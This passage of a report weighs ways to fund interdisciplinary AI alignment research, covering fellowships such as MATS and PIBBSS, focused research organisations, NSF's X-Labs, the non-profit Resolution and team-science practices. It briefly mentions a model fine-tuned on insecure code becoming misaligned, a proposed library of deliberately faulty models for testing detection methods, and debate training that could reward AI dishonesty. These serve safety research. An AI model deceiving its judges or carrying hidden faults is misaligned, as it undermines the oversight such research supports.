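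MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* (2026) calls the multipliers "essentially optimal", meaning only that they came close to the best possible prediction of which applicants the research streams would rank as candidates. If the streams prefer people who already know the field, a formula that favours those people will predict the streams' choices well. The test also covered only 480 applicants who had reached the last stage, after the discount had already affected who got that far. The cohort had only just started, so nobody knew whether its fellows from distant fields would do worse.

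The same test was more encouraging for outsiders. When the analysis fitted the weights to the data, machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5 per cent of the score to zero, while mathematics rose from 7 to 23 per cent. The improvement in prediction was small enough to be due to chance, but if the result holds up, MATS could admit more mathematicians and physicists without asking its mentors to change their preferences.

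References may work against newcomers as well. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) found that research streams ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of those without one. The analysis recommends drawing reviewers' attention to such referees, which looks like a mistake. A strong economist who has never met anyone in AI safety would lose out, and the programme would gain very little, because these references did little to improve predictions of mentors' ratings once other information was available.

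### What fellows say they gained

The most recent alumni evidence comes from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, to which MATS (2026) received 123 replies. Alumni could credit the programme's impact on them to several things:

| What MATS gave them | Number who named it |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
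| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

The page's written summary presents connections and CVs as the main benefits and skill as a lesser one. The table, however, ranks skill narrowly first. The summary would be fair if it meant that CVs, connections and references together outnumber skill, but people could name more than one benefit, so their counts can't simply be added.

Whether a fellowship gives someone new skills or a better CV matters to a funder, because new skills let them do research they couldn't do before, while a better CV may only help them get a job that another capable person would have taken. The two are harder to separate for someone from another field, since an alignment team may not know how to judge a record in ecology but can use a mentor's reference to assess the applicant.

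Some people need more than one fellowship to make the move. Of 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other. About 12 per cent had done another beforehand, 11 per cent did another afterwards, and a few did both. A second fellowship may be a good use of money if three months is too short to change fields. But adding up the success rates of different programmes could count the same person more than once.

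The low share of fellows with an earlier fellowship also suggests that most were new to such programs, but it doesn't show whether they came from outside computer science. A machine-learning graduate who goes straight to MATS and a philosopher who goes straight to PIBBSS both count as having no earlier fellowship.

### Careers or discoveries?

Fellowships may not make alignment more interdisciplinary, even if they led to every career change described above. Fellows have three months to produce something, and the quickest way is to use their mentors' methods. A neuroscientist may arrive with a new way of thinking about networks and leave as a competent interpretability researcher who doesn't use it.

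Some evidence supports this. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS mainly places people as "iterators", who make progress through repeated experiments. The share of "connectors", who link theory to experiment and open up new lines of work, seems to have fallen, although their number has probably grown along with the programme. PIBBSS projects moved towards present-day machine learning in 2024, and the organisers said afterwards that they wanted a better balance. One mentor that year praised a project as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", comparing it with what interpretability researchers were already doing.

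Companies that run fellowships have an even stronger reason to train people in existing methods. Anthropic reports that over 80 per cent of its first fellows produced papers and over 40 per cent then joined the company. The fellowship is partly a way for Anthropic to assess potential employees, and most employers hire for work they already have.

The projects suggest the objection is too strong, at least for PIBBSS. In 2024, fellows applied theories of cultural evolution to groups of language models, used ideas from neuroscience to study how models learn from examples in a prompt, and tried applying formal measures of emergence to AI safety. The year before, Matthew Lutz used research on army ants to explore what groups of AI agents might do that a single agent couldn't. Even a failed transfer can be informative. One 2023 fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't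 import one-to-one" and that some might be of no use in interpretability. If someone writes this down, another neuroscientist could avoid spending a summer rediscovering it.

Most of these are still outputs or early attempts. The better reply to the objection is that combining two fields takes longer than three months, and that someone has to learn the existing methods before they can see what is missing from them. At Harvard, too, less similar partners seemed to need longer to become productive. Counting careers is therefore reasonable early on, as long as the organisers later check what those careers produced. Sometimes the results are indirect. One early MATS fellow later organised two conferences on alignment and singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and thought they probably wouldn't have happened without the programme.

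PIBBSS should arguably also be judged by its best results rather than its average ones. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, by someone who gave it $25,000, describes its research as mainly "blue sky" work. Some of that work has a low chance of paying off but might become critical if more conventional approaches fail. The same funder thought MATS had the better overall mix. Both views seem reasonable, but a programme that asks for patience should say in advance which few results it hopes for, because otherwise it can excuse any number of failures.

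Organisers could do more to stop fellows from drifting into existing alignment work. A second mentor from the fellow's own discipline would cost little and could point out when a project had stopped using that discipline. Longer posts would also help, because they give people time to learn a second field without giving up the first. PrincInt, for example, has advertised two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability. According to MATS, about three-quarters of its fellows already continue into a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, so much of the necessary time and money is already available.

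MATS could also test its discount for distant experience by reserving ten places in a cohort for applicants who would have reached the final stage without the discount, then comparing their work with everyone else's after two years. Ten people would be too few to settle the matter, but MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so the sample would grow quickly.

MATS is also well placed to repeat the NIH comparison. None of the PIBBSS or MATS evaluations above compares fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, yet MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in summer 2026. Following those who never received a place would show how many reached alignment anyway. In a single cohort, only a gap of at least 15 to 20 percentage points between the two groups would be distinguishable from chance, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts to detect an effect as small as the NIH's.

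## What can a focused research organisation do that grants cannot?

Fellowships and grants usually pay for one person or a small group for a few months or years. Some useful work needs twenty people, many of them engineers, for five years, and produces a tool rather than a series of papers. Focused research organisations (FROs) exist to do that work.

*Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) proposed the format to the next US administration. It argued that universities encourage researchers to seek individual credit, which discourages systematic teamwork, while companies encourage teamwork but have little reason to give the results away. Neither is therefore well suited to building public tools that require a coordinated team.

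In the proposed design, a chief executive or chief technology officer runs each focused research organisation (FRO), and its full-time staff come from universities and industry. The FRO works towards one measurable goal and has $25 million to $75 million to spend over five to seven years, roughly ten times what a typical academic grant provides. It releases or licenses its results, then closes. A company or a public facility may take over what it built, but funders renew the FRO only in exceptional cases.

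A focused research organisation (FRO) could help fields combine. When an economist and an engineer share a grant, each still needs papers that their own department will count. In an FRO they have the same employer, and their product won't work until their parts fit together. Big government research programmes don't usually integrate researchers this closely. According to Convergent Research's *Get involved*, programmes modelled on the US defence research agency DARPA coordinate teams at existing organisations, each with its own sub-project.

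### Which problems suit an FRO?

In the Federation of American Scientists' interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone said a project probably isn't a focused research organisation (FRO) if an existing institution could do the work with more money, or if the project is too broad. Marblestone advised founders to know what they will build, why it will be far better than what exists and how other people will come to use it. They should not propose to solve a general area, investigate a question or form a strong collaboration.

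The first test rules out many worthwhile projects. A university team that wants to survey 5,000 people about AI needs a bigger grant rather than a new organisation. Software that ten engineers have to build and maintain for years is a better candidate for a focused research organisation, because universities rarely provide that kind of engineering team.

Rodriques was less strict in the same interview, saying that five years of up-front money is a good guideline but that a mission could take three or seven years, or need three separate projects. Flexibility about time seems sensible, but allowing several projects weakens the second test, because almost any institute could describe itself as several projects with one mission.

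In 2021, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches and supports FROs. According to their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, it looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. They think perhaps 100 to 200 gaps in science would suit the format, but this is a rough guess. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) estimates about 100 by assuming 20 fundamental fields with a few bottlenecks each.

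### What the first FROs have produced

Convergent Research's *About us* reports almost a dozen focused research organisations (FROs) and almost $400 million from more than 30 funders. If all the money went to the FROs, they received an average of about $36 million each. The first round of the Alignment Project funded 60 projects for about the same amount, so an alignment funder has to judge whether one FRO would achieve more than 60 grants would.

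The most quoted result comes from proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists that FROs had improved the field's cost-performance 27-fold. Marblestone and Gamick describe what is probably the same achievement more narrowly, saying that one FRO, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, developed methods for running nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* described the result as a 27-fold reduction in the cost of proteomics.

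Making a machine 27 times as productive doesn't necessarily make a finished analysis 27 times cheaper. If a laboratory spends $80 of every $100 on machine time and $20 on preparing samples, the improvement cuts the $80 to about $3 but leaves the $20 unchanged. The total falls to about $23, a little over a fourfold reduction. The real proportions may be more favourable, but a funder should ask what a user now pays for a finished analysis.

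The Lean FRO is the most relevant to alignment. It works on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Mathematicians can therefore rely on a stranger's proof without going through every line, and AI systems that write proofs can have their work tested immediately and dependably. Marblestone credits software from FROs with helping to create an AI-for-mathematics industry that includes companies worth over $1 billion.

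Lean is the best example so far of progress rather than just output, because people outside the project rely on it. It is harder to tell how much of that is due to the FRO, since Lean already existed when Convergent's founders picked it out as software worth supporting, and AI companies would have wanted a proof checker anyway. The FRO's most likely contribution is steady engineering, which volunteers and academics find hard to provide. Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, helps fund Convergent, which may mean that a user valued the work enough to pay for it, but the list of funders doesn't show which FROs each one supports.

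Other FROs have published a large map of which drugs act on which biological targets and a global atlas of how well the ocean would absorb carbon dioxide if people made seawater more alkaline. These are substantial outputs, but it will take longer to find out whether they change what other researchers do.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the format. Marblestone runs Convergent, and the Federation of American Scientists published the original proposal, both of whose authors were fellows there. None of these accounts compares an FRO with what the same money would have produced as grants. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

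### Where FROs have struggled

Marblestone and Gamick are fairly open about their difficulties, but they don't name an FRO that failed or missed its main goal. With almost a dozen risky projects, a few disappointments are likely by now or soon. Their account is more useful as advice to founders than as a record of how often FROs succeed.

Convergent first copied DARPA's practice of setting exact milestones years ahead, but found that research didn't keep to the schedule. The usual start-up measures, such as revenue and user numbers, didn't suit the work either. Convergent now advises teams to keep one long-term goal, revise their near-term goals several times a year and choose in advance the points at which they will decide whether to continue.

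Revising targets every few months is probably the right way to run research, but it makes progress harder for the funder to judge, because a team that rewrites its targets can always be on schedule. The funder and the team therefore need to agree in advance on the decision points and on the result that would lead the team to stop.

Some founders also found it hard to make big decisions quickly, release imperfect work or manage a fast-growing staff, which a doctorate doesn't teach. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and experienced managers from early on. Rodriques has seen founders with secure funding decide they no longer need to publish or talk to funders, which cuts them off from criticism.

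Convergent has had little trouble attracting scientists overall, but it struggles to match large technology companies' pay for some senior posts. An alignment FRO would probably find matching pay even harder, since it would compete with AI companies for the same engineers.

### The American government tries a version

In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a plan to give independent research teams $10 million to $50 million a year, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork*. The American Institute of Physics reported that NSF expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but choosing them took longer. NSF launched the programme in May 2026 as X-Labs, with $1.5 billion to invest over the next decade. Tech Labs had been a provisional name, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NSF Launches $1.5 Billion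 Independent X-Labs Initiative Targeting Quantum and Sensing Technologies*.

NSF made the first selections on 7 December 2026, when seven teams that build scientific instruments entered negotiations for a trial phase. One team, hosted by the Chicago Quantum Exchange, plans to use fluorescent proteins as quantum sensors inside living cells. NSF chose it from more than 300 applicants, and it could receive up to $1.5 million at first and later up to $50 million a year. The programme's leaders told Ruiz (2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*) that the trial lasts about nine months.

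The trial phase is worth copying. Spending $1.5 million to find out whether a team deserves $50 million a year is cheap, and a trial lets people show what they can do instead of describing it. Marblestone and Gamick want something similar for FROs, with enough money to tackle the first few obstacles before anyone commits to the full project.

X-Labs depart from the FRO model in other ways. NSF wants them to produce commercially viable platforms ready for private investment, and a company, Qualla Labs, leads the protein-sensor team. Rodriques had urged agencies to support open-source and pre-commercial work, because the private sector already does the rest well. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, also likes the idea of funding teams rather than projects, whereas Marblestone's tests start with the product. None of the five topics so far is alignment, although one covers AI for physical systems.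 The programme will eventually provide evidence about large independent teams, but much less about public tools.

The best-known critic of the X-Labs programme is Pierre Azoulay of MIT. According to Pacheco-Torgal's (2026) summary of his essay in *Science*, Azoulay agrees that grants are bureaucratic and conservative, but warns that institutes with block funding could create new hierarchies and concentrate power. Grants also let scientists move around, seek money from several sources and train graduate students. Other critics worry that X-Labs take money from ordinary research. The Federation of American Scientists disputes this, putting the programme at about 2 per cent of NSF's research budget.

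An FRO that closes after five years has little time to become entrenched, so it largely avoids the first of Azoulay's objections, but not the one about training. Both objections apply to a large institute with no closing date.

### Resolution's case for one large organisation

Alignment now has its own large experiment, a non-profit called Resolution that launched in 2026. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that it launched as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later, after discovering a start-up with the same name. One founder, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project. Another, Daniel Murfet, left a tenured post in pure mathematics and became head of research at Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment.

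In its launch post, Resolution said it aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. A handful of research directors will report to Irving, and each will run one area with substantial freedom over its direction, culture and hiring. Possible areas include learning theory, game theory and scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't check unaided.

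The main reason to combine these areas is that partial success in one might fill a gap in another. Debate, for example, is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy when both sides play well, but that only helps if training produces systems that play that way. Learning theory could help predict which strategies training will reach, and so whether the guarantee would hold in practice. A result that combined the two would be interdisciplinary in the strict sense.

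A single organisation can also avoid duplicated costs. AI companies may refuse to give outsiders their most advanced models without good security. If adequate security cost $3 million a year, five separate groups would spend $15 million a year, while one organisation would spend $3 million. Separate groups would also each have to pay engineers to build tools for automated research, on which Resolution is relying heavily.

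Resolution also expected, correctly, that one big organisation would raise money more easily than several small ones. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, ran the essay contest described in the section on prizes. The full grant is more than Resolution first hoped to raise, and over four times the average for Convergent's FROs.

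Easier fundraising helps Resolution, but not necessarily alignment. If the money would otherwise have gone to smaller groups, the field gains only if Resolution uses it better. The founders acknowledge this and promise to advocate for smaller groups with funders. The grant also includes a small budget for passing money on to others.

Having several approaches is not in itself a reason to merge. Suppose five approaches each have a 10 per cent chance of working and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one works is

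1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

whoever employs the researchers. A merger might even lower that figure, because approaches that share a leader, a funder and a set of tools can fail for the same reason. Giving the directors real independence should reduce this risk, though it also makes it easier for them to ignore one another.

### Are six rounds too few?

The founders argue that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a few years away, separate groups that share ideas every six months will get very few rounds of exchange. Over three years they would get six, while colleagues who talked every week would get about 150.

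The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because people need time to do something with an idea before they have anything new to exchange. If *T* is the time available, *g* the gap between meetings and *w* the time it takes to work an idea through, then roughly

rounds = T / (the larger of g and w)

If each idea takes three months of work, weekly meetings give 12 useful rounds in three years. Doubling the number from six would be well worthwhile, but 12 is still far fewer than 150. The case for frequent meetings gets stronger if automated research shortens *w*, the work time per idea, because waiting for the next meeting then wastes a larger share of the time.

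People can also meet more often without sharing an employer. Two groups could hold a joint meeting every month for the price of some flights, or lend each other staff for a summer. Resolution cites the earlier collaboration between Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as a main reason for joining forces, but that work took place between separate organisations. Some of Resolution's own staff will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere, so they will miss the chance conversations in Berkeley that its founders value.

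The Scialog seating results give the argument some support and the Harvard publication results give it little, but neither study examined years of daily contact.

Rodriques and Marblestone's argument about credit may be a better case for a merger. Inside one organisation, an engineer can spend four months on a learning theorist's problem without applying for a grant or negotiating whose name goes first on the paper. Frequent meetings between separate groups don't remove these obstacles.

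### Does Resolution pass the FRO tests?

Resolution has the full-time staff and start-up speed of an FRO, and it publishes quickly and openly by default. It differs from an FRO in most other respects.

| | Convergent's FROs | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One tool, dataset or method | Greater confidence that advanced AI will be aligned |
| Staff | 10 to 30 | 40 to 80 planned within two years |
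| Money | $20 million to $50 million | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |
| Lifetime | Three to seven years | No end date in the launch plan |
| Choice of work | The product determines whom to hire | The directors who join help determine the areas |

Resolution clearly fails the test of breadth. "Greater confidence" is a worthy aim, but nobody could inspect it after five years and decide whether the team had built it. Resolution also expects its final set of research areas to depend on which directors it can recruit (last row of the table). A good university department works this way, but it is roughly the opposite of Marblestone's advice to start with what you will build.

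The other test is less clear-cut and doesn't settle much here. Timaeus could have hired more engineers with a larger grant, and groups such as the Alignment Research Center are also growing. Resolution would reply that small non-profits can't manage the engineering or security that the work now requires. That is plausible, but a small non-profit with $108 million would grow.

Resolution has since come to resemble an institute more closely by taking on a team in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for something to reason and act in a world it is part of. The team plans to work on concepts, trust and legitimacy, and the foundations of game theory. Its announcement describes the work as unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. That is candid, but it fits poorly with the founders' concern about how many rounds of exchange they can complete before the deadline.

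The Institute for Progress' *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* separates institutions for breakthrough basic science (X01) from focused non-profits that build tools (X02). Rodriques places FROs in the second group, but Resolution mostly belongs in the first, so X01 is a better label for it. Lean's success is therefore poor evidence that Resolution will succeed, though this is no criticism of Resolution's plan, since Resolution doesn't call itself an FRO.

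One part of Resolution could become an FRO. Its engineers will build software for running and checking automated research, a defined product with obvious users. The founders hope to share it with other alignment groups, but they aren't sure how sharing would fit with the security that AI companies may demand. A separate team without access to secret models might therefore be better placed to build a public version.

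### Who loses the people?

Resolution admits two drawbacks. It will try to hire some of the few alignment researchers experienced enough to found a team, and it doesn't currently plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring.

When a senior researcher moves to Resolution, the field gains the difference between what they do there and what they would have done in their old job, minus any harm to the group they leave. A group of four that loses its leader may lose most of its output, so the field could easily end up worse off even if Resolution makes that leader 30 per cent more productive. The net effect looks better when researchers come from AI companies or from tenured posts in other fields, as Murfet did, because no small alignment group loses them.

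Resolution's recruitment may also help explain why the Alignment Project was unlikely to run again in 2026, though the timing doesn't prove a connection. Running an open call takes experienced staff, and they can't do that while working at Resolution.

The policy on beginners is reasonable for Resolution but would be bad for everyone else if other large groups adopted it. Fellowships bring in physicists and philosophers who then need a first proper job with a mentor. Resolution could still take on established scholars from other fields, so it may benefit from other disciplines while doing little to train newcomers from them. The founders say they would welcome ideas for posts similar to postdoctoral positions. Coefficient Giving could reasonably ask them to spend one per cent of their grant, $1.6 million, on ten such posts for a year at $160,000 each, based at smaller groups that have time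 to mentor.

### Alignment work that would suit an FRO

Some alignment work fits Marblestone's tests much better. Marblestone and Gamick ran an open call for FRO ideas with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which included "math for safe AI" as a subject. They received nearly 100 applications across all subjects and gave five teams a six-month residency to develop their plans. One of the ideas was for hardware that helps enforce rules about AI. Convergent is also looking into FROs for controlling AI systems.

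A public library of flawed models may be the best project for a focused research organisation (FRO). The FRO could train several hundred networks, giving some of them a known fault, such as the misalignment that GPT-4o developed after fine-tuning on insecure code, and leaving others sound. It would save each network at many points during training and keep a full record of the data. Learning theorists could then study when a fault first appears, and security researchers could test whether their methods detect it, without each group training its own models. The work needs a lot of engineering and earns academics little credit. AI companies could do it, but they have commercial reasons to keep their training data private.

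A shared dataset of people's preferences, including the disagreements that developers often discard, is a less clear case for a focused research organisation. If 50,000 people in many countries each made 100 comparisons, at one minute per comparison and $15 an hour, their pay would come to $1.25 million. A university could run that survey with a large grant, so a single survey fails the first test. The dataset would pass only if it needed years of upkeep, with new questions as models change and software that let any developer test a voting rule on the results.

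A library of alignment theorems in Lean may not need a focused research organisation either, since a grant to people who already write Lean might be enough. The library would be valuable if AI systems start to produce more proofs about alignment than anyone can read, because a computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions. Someone would still have to judge whether the definition of "safe" is any good.

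A funder could test the model library for about $1 million before paying for all of it. In six months, a small team could train 20 networks and give them to five outside groups from different fields. If none of the groups found them useful, the funder would save perhaps $30 million. The team should also decide early who will look after the library when the FRO closes. A government institute seems the natural choice, since some of the models would be designed to misbehave and someone will have to decide who can download them.

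## What helps a mixed team work once it has been formed?

A grant, a sandpit or a new organisation can put a psychologist and an engineer on the same project, but the two may still produce separate work. Combining their fields takes time that a single-field team doesn't need. The measures meant to help, known as team-science interventions, are mostly cheap, but few researchers have tested them on scientists.

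### What mixing costs

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, estimated the cost to individual careers, in a draft of an article that a journal published in 2017. They collected about 32,000 articles by 854 scientists at 52 American research centres that work with industry. They scored each article by the fields of the works it cited:

score = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of references in field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between fields i and j, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every pairing of fields, including each field with itself. An article that draws equally on two fields scores 0.1 if their similarity is 0.8, and 0.4 if the similarity is 0.2.

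A 10 per cent increase in a scientist's score was associated with 7.7 per cent fewer articles over a career and 6.9 per cent more citations per article. These nearly cancel out, so total citations would barely change. Other researchers would use the work about as much as before, but the author would have fewer publications to show a hiring committee.

Part of this gap may reflect who chooses mixed work. When Leahey and colleagues compared each scientist's more and less interdisciplinary years, the loss of output was only about a fifth as large. That comparison controls for fixed differences between people, but it would miss the effect of a slow project that reduces output for several years afterwards. The sample was also mostly scientists and engineers, so the result is weak evidence about philosophers.

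Most of the delay for mixed teams seems to come early. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) identifies planning, coordinating and carrying out the research as the largest hurdle. If so, better support in the first few months would help these teams more than friendlier journals would.

Distance makes collaboration harder. *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects spread over more universities did less to coordinate their work and had fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. The lower level of coordination statistically explained the worse results. Dividing up responsibilities and passing on knowledge were the coordination activities that best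 predicted success.

*Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2003), an earlier paper by the same pair, covers 62 collaborations. According to a later abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, problems in these collaborations came from involving many universities, not many disciplines. This is consistent with the publication figures, because a project can succeed even if its members publish less than they would have alone. It suggests that an economist and a computer scientist at one university may have an easier time working together than two computer scientists on different continents.

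### Why the work goes slowly

The most obvious problem is that members use the same word to mean different things. To an economist, a preference is usually a ranking that explains someone's choices. A psychologist may think people partly make up their preferences when asked about them. An engineer training a reward model may use the word to mean a single click on the better of two answers. All three could agree to "measure preferences" and discover months later that they had planned different studies.

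Researchers from different fields also disagree about what settles a question. A mathematician wants a proof, and an experimental psychologist wants a large enough sample and a prediction made in advance. Machine-learning researchers often want a method to beat the existing ones on several models. Each standard is reasonable, but a team will take longer if it tries to meet all of them, and some members won't believe the result if the team picks only one.

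The remaining problems concern careers. *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (2010), a set of slides on work in progress, lists differences between institutions, including which journals rank highest, how authorship works and whether promotion rewards interdisciplinary work. Computer scientists publish many of their main results at conferences with fixed deadlines, whereas a psychologist may need a journal article. These differences are hard to talk through because nobody on the team can change them.

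### Small teams and slow starts

A larger team can cover more fields, but the number of working relationships grows faster than the number of people. Four people form six pairs, eight form 28 and sixteen form 120. The National Academies cite Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), who found that large teams tend to develop existing ideas quickly, while small teams produce more innovative work that takes longer to have an impact.

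This is a correlation, and people may choose small teams for exploratory problems and large ones for problems they already understand. It still seems sensible to begin an uncertain alignment project with three or four people and hire engineers once the idea looks promising. But in another study that the National Academies describe, adding new members did more harm to small teams than to large ones, as measured by later citations.

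American tobacco-research centres that combined several fields published less at first than individual investigators with ordinary grants in the same area, but they caught up and ended with a higher overall publication rate (Hall and colleagues, 2012). The comparison covered up to ten years of publications, and the two groups' articles appeared in journals of similar standing.

Funders didn't allocate the money at random, and the people who win a large centre may be better organised to begin with. Publication counts also don't show whether the centres combined their fields or just housed them together. The slow start is the more useful finding for a funder. A funder who compared the two after two years, a length many of UKRI's applicants thought too short, could have cut off the centres just before they began to do well.

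### How good is the evidence on helping teams?

The National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found few studies of science teams. Most of their recommendations come from research on teams in general, including those in business, health care and the military. Much of the support for the recommended practices is "anecdotal or correlational", and some recommendations rest on the committee's own experience.

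Part of the explanation is that scientists are hard to study. Studying a team properly means recruiting everyone in it and following them for years. According to the National Academies, busy scientists are reluctant to take part, and some doubt the value of surveys and interviews. Funders that pay for large teams have also funded very little research on how those teams work.

Results from other settings can still be useful, but more for some problems than for others. Surgical teams and research teams both suffer if nobody knows who is responsible for a task. But a research team may also have to spend a month deciding what would count as success, which a surgical team rarely has to do.

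### Agreeing in writing

A collaboration agreement, or team charter, is a document that members write together at the start of a project. In some versions, each member first answers a set of questions alone. The team then compares answers, sometimes with a facilitator who makes sure everyone speaks. Members record who will do what, how they will make decisions, who will be an author and how they will handle conflict. They all sign it and review it when the project or its membership changes.

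A mixed team benefits when its members each answer a question alone before discussing it. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one member has, which defeats the purpose of mixing disciplines. A philosopher who has written down an objection beforehand is more likely to raise it.

The studies reviewed by the National Academies link charters to better communication, more effort and more satisfied members. One study covered nearly 1,900 teams. Charters usually don't improve a team's performance directly, which makes sense because an agreement about authorship can't fix a bad experiment. But performance rose when teams also had the right expertise or a good plan for the task itself.

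Most of these studies used students or teams outside science. Students on a course project share a deadline and usually a grade, whereas a psychologist and an engineer may need different publications from the same work. A charter might matter more in research because team members have more to disagree about, but nobody has shown that it does.

Funders could make such agreements standard practice at little cost. An earlier National Academies committee recommended in 2015 that funders require a collaboration plan in team proposals and ask how the team will integrate its disciplines throughout the project. A plan written only to satisfy a funder probably does little good, so funders would do better to ask for a short outline in the proposal and pay for the team to spend a day writing the full agreement after the award.

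### Talking about assumptions

An agreement about tasks doesn't help much if team members understand the research question differently. Structured dialogue is meant to expose those differences early. In the Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, a well-known version, members rate how far they agree with statements about research, such as the claim that a good study has to test a hypothesis. A facilitator then leads a discussion that focuses on the statements they rated differently.

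Teams can then write a shared glossary, in which they either agree on one meaning for a word or record that members use it differently. They can also draw a diagram of the problem together, which can be easier to argue about than an abstract principle because someone can point to a missing arrow.

The National Academies call open dialogue about assumptions a "proven" way to help science teams integrate their work. That looks too strong, given how little experimental evidence they report for any practice. They also describe a programme in which members turned their individual understandings of a problem into shared diagrams. The programme changed some attitudes but has not yet been rigorously tested.

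The argument for dialogue is stronger than the evidence that it works. If two members hold incompatible definitions, the team will have to deal with the conflict eventually, and changing a definition before an experiment takes much less work than repeating the experiment. The main risk is that a team spends weeks on philosophical differences that don't affect its project. A good rule would be to discuss a disagreement only until the members know whether it changes what they will do next.

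### Training and debriefs

Training for science teams has had modest results. Morgan and colleagues (2021) studied a workshop held over two half-days for university staff who had won seed money for interdisciplinary work. Afterwards, participants rated themselves more ready to collaborate and showed more trust. Their teams did not become clearer about roles, goals or procedures, although the workshop covered these topics.

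Hawk and colleagues (2024) had a comparison group and followed people for longer. Early-career researchers attended an "innovation lab", where facilitators led them through creative problem-solving exercises, and became more likely to say they would apply for grants. But up to 21 months later, their attitudes to collaboration and their research output differed little, if at all, from those of scientists who had done the host institute's normal activities. The National Academies report both studies, which together are a good reason not to judge a workshop by how its participants feel on the last day.

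Debriefs have much stronger evidence, nearly all of it from outside science. In a debrief after a flight, an operation or a military exercise, the people involved compare what they meant to do with what happened, discuss which actions helped, and decide what to change next time. Debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent in a 2013 analysis of many studies, and by even more in a later analysis that included more studies.

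A research team shouldn't expect a 25 per cent gain from debriefs. A flight crew repeats similar tasks every week and can use a lesson almost immediately, while a research team might run two large experiments a year. Crews can also usually tell whether they landed the plane well. However, the National Academies note that debriefs are especially useful for complex, ambiguous tasks with no built-in feedback, and much alignment research fits that description.

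Debriefs also take so little time that they would be worthwhile even if they helped far less than in other settings. Suppose three researchers spend a combined 2,000 hours on a project and hold ten 20-minute debriefs, which take ten hours of their combined time. If the debriefs improve the team's work by 2.5 per cent, a tenth of the improvement seen in other settings, the benefit is equivalent to about 50 hours of work. Short sessions that the team leads itself seem to work well for group tasks, so there is no need to hire a facilitator.

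### Sharing a building or employing a connector

Putting everyone in one place is more expensive, and the evidence for it is mixed. The National Academies report a consensus that meeting face to face makes science teams more effective, especially when they are solving problems or building trust. According to the abstract that NESCent reproduces, bringing distant researchers together only slightly reduced the harm from involving many universities. *Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams* (2007) found that face-to-face meetings did not significantly reduce coordination problems, though teams that used email reported fewer.

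Teams in trouble may meet more often, which would hide some of the benefit of meeting. Video calls have also improved since 2007. Still, the findings are a weak basis for asking people to relocate. A mixed team could get much of the benefit by spending a few days together when it designs the study and again when the first results arrive.

The alternative is to give each site a fairly independent task, so that people need to talk less. The 2015 committee suggested considering this for dispersed teams, and it does save time. But if the philosophers write their part in Edinburgh while the engineers run experiments in Toronto, the two fields can easily go back to working separately. Teams should probably divide the execution but design the research and interpret the results together.

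A larger team may need a connector, someone employed to translate between fields, notice when members are talking past one another and keep track of decisions. The connector needs to know enough about each field to ask useful questions, but doesn't have to be a leading researcher in any of them. In one case study, teams with an outside facilitator tended to do better when members took equal turns speaking. This is weak evidence for hiring a connector, and equal turns may be a sign that a team already gets on well.

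Good connectors are also hard to keep. *Organizational change readiness for team science* (2026) describes the lack of a secure career path for people whose main contribution is helping others collaborate. A university that promotes people for their own publications gives connectors a strong reason to move to other work.

If a full-time connector costs £80,000 a year, one day a week for two years costs £32,000, about 7 per cent of an average Alignment Project grant. That could be a good use of money for a team of eight, which has 28 working relationships, but a team of three can do the connector's job themselves.

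### Can people judge AI arguments?

Suppose a machine-learning researcher, a psychologist and a philosopher want to know whether people can judge arguments written by an AI system. The answer matters because training AI systems through debate could reward dishonesty if judges prefer the more persuasive side to the correct one.

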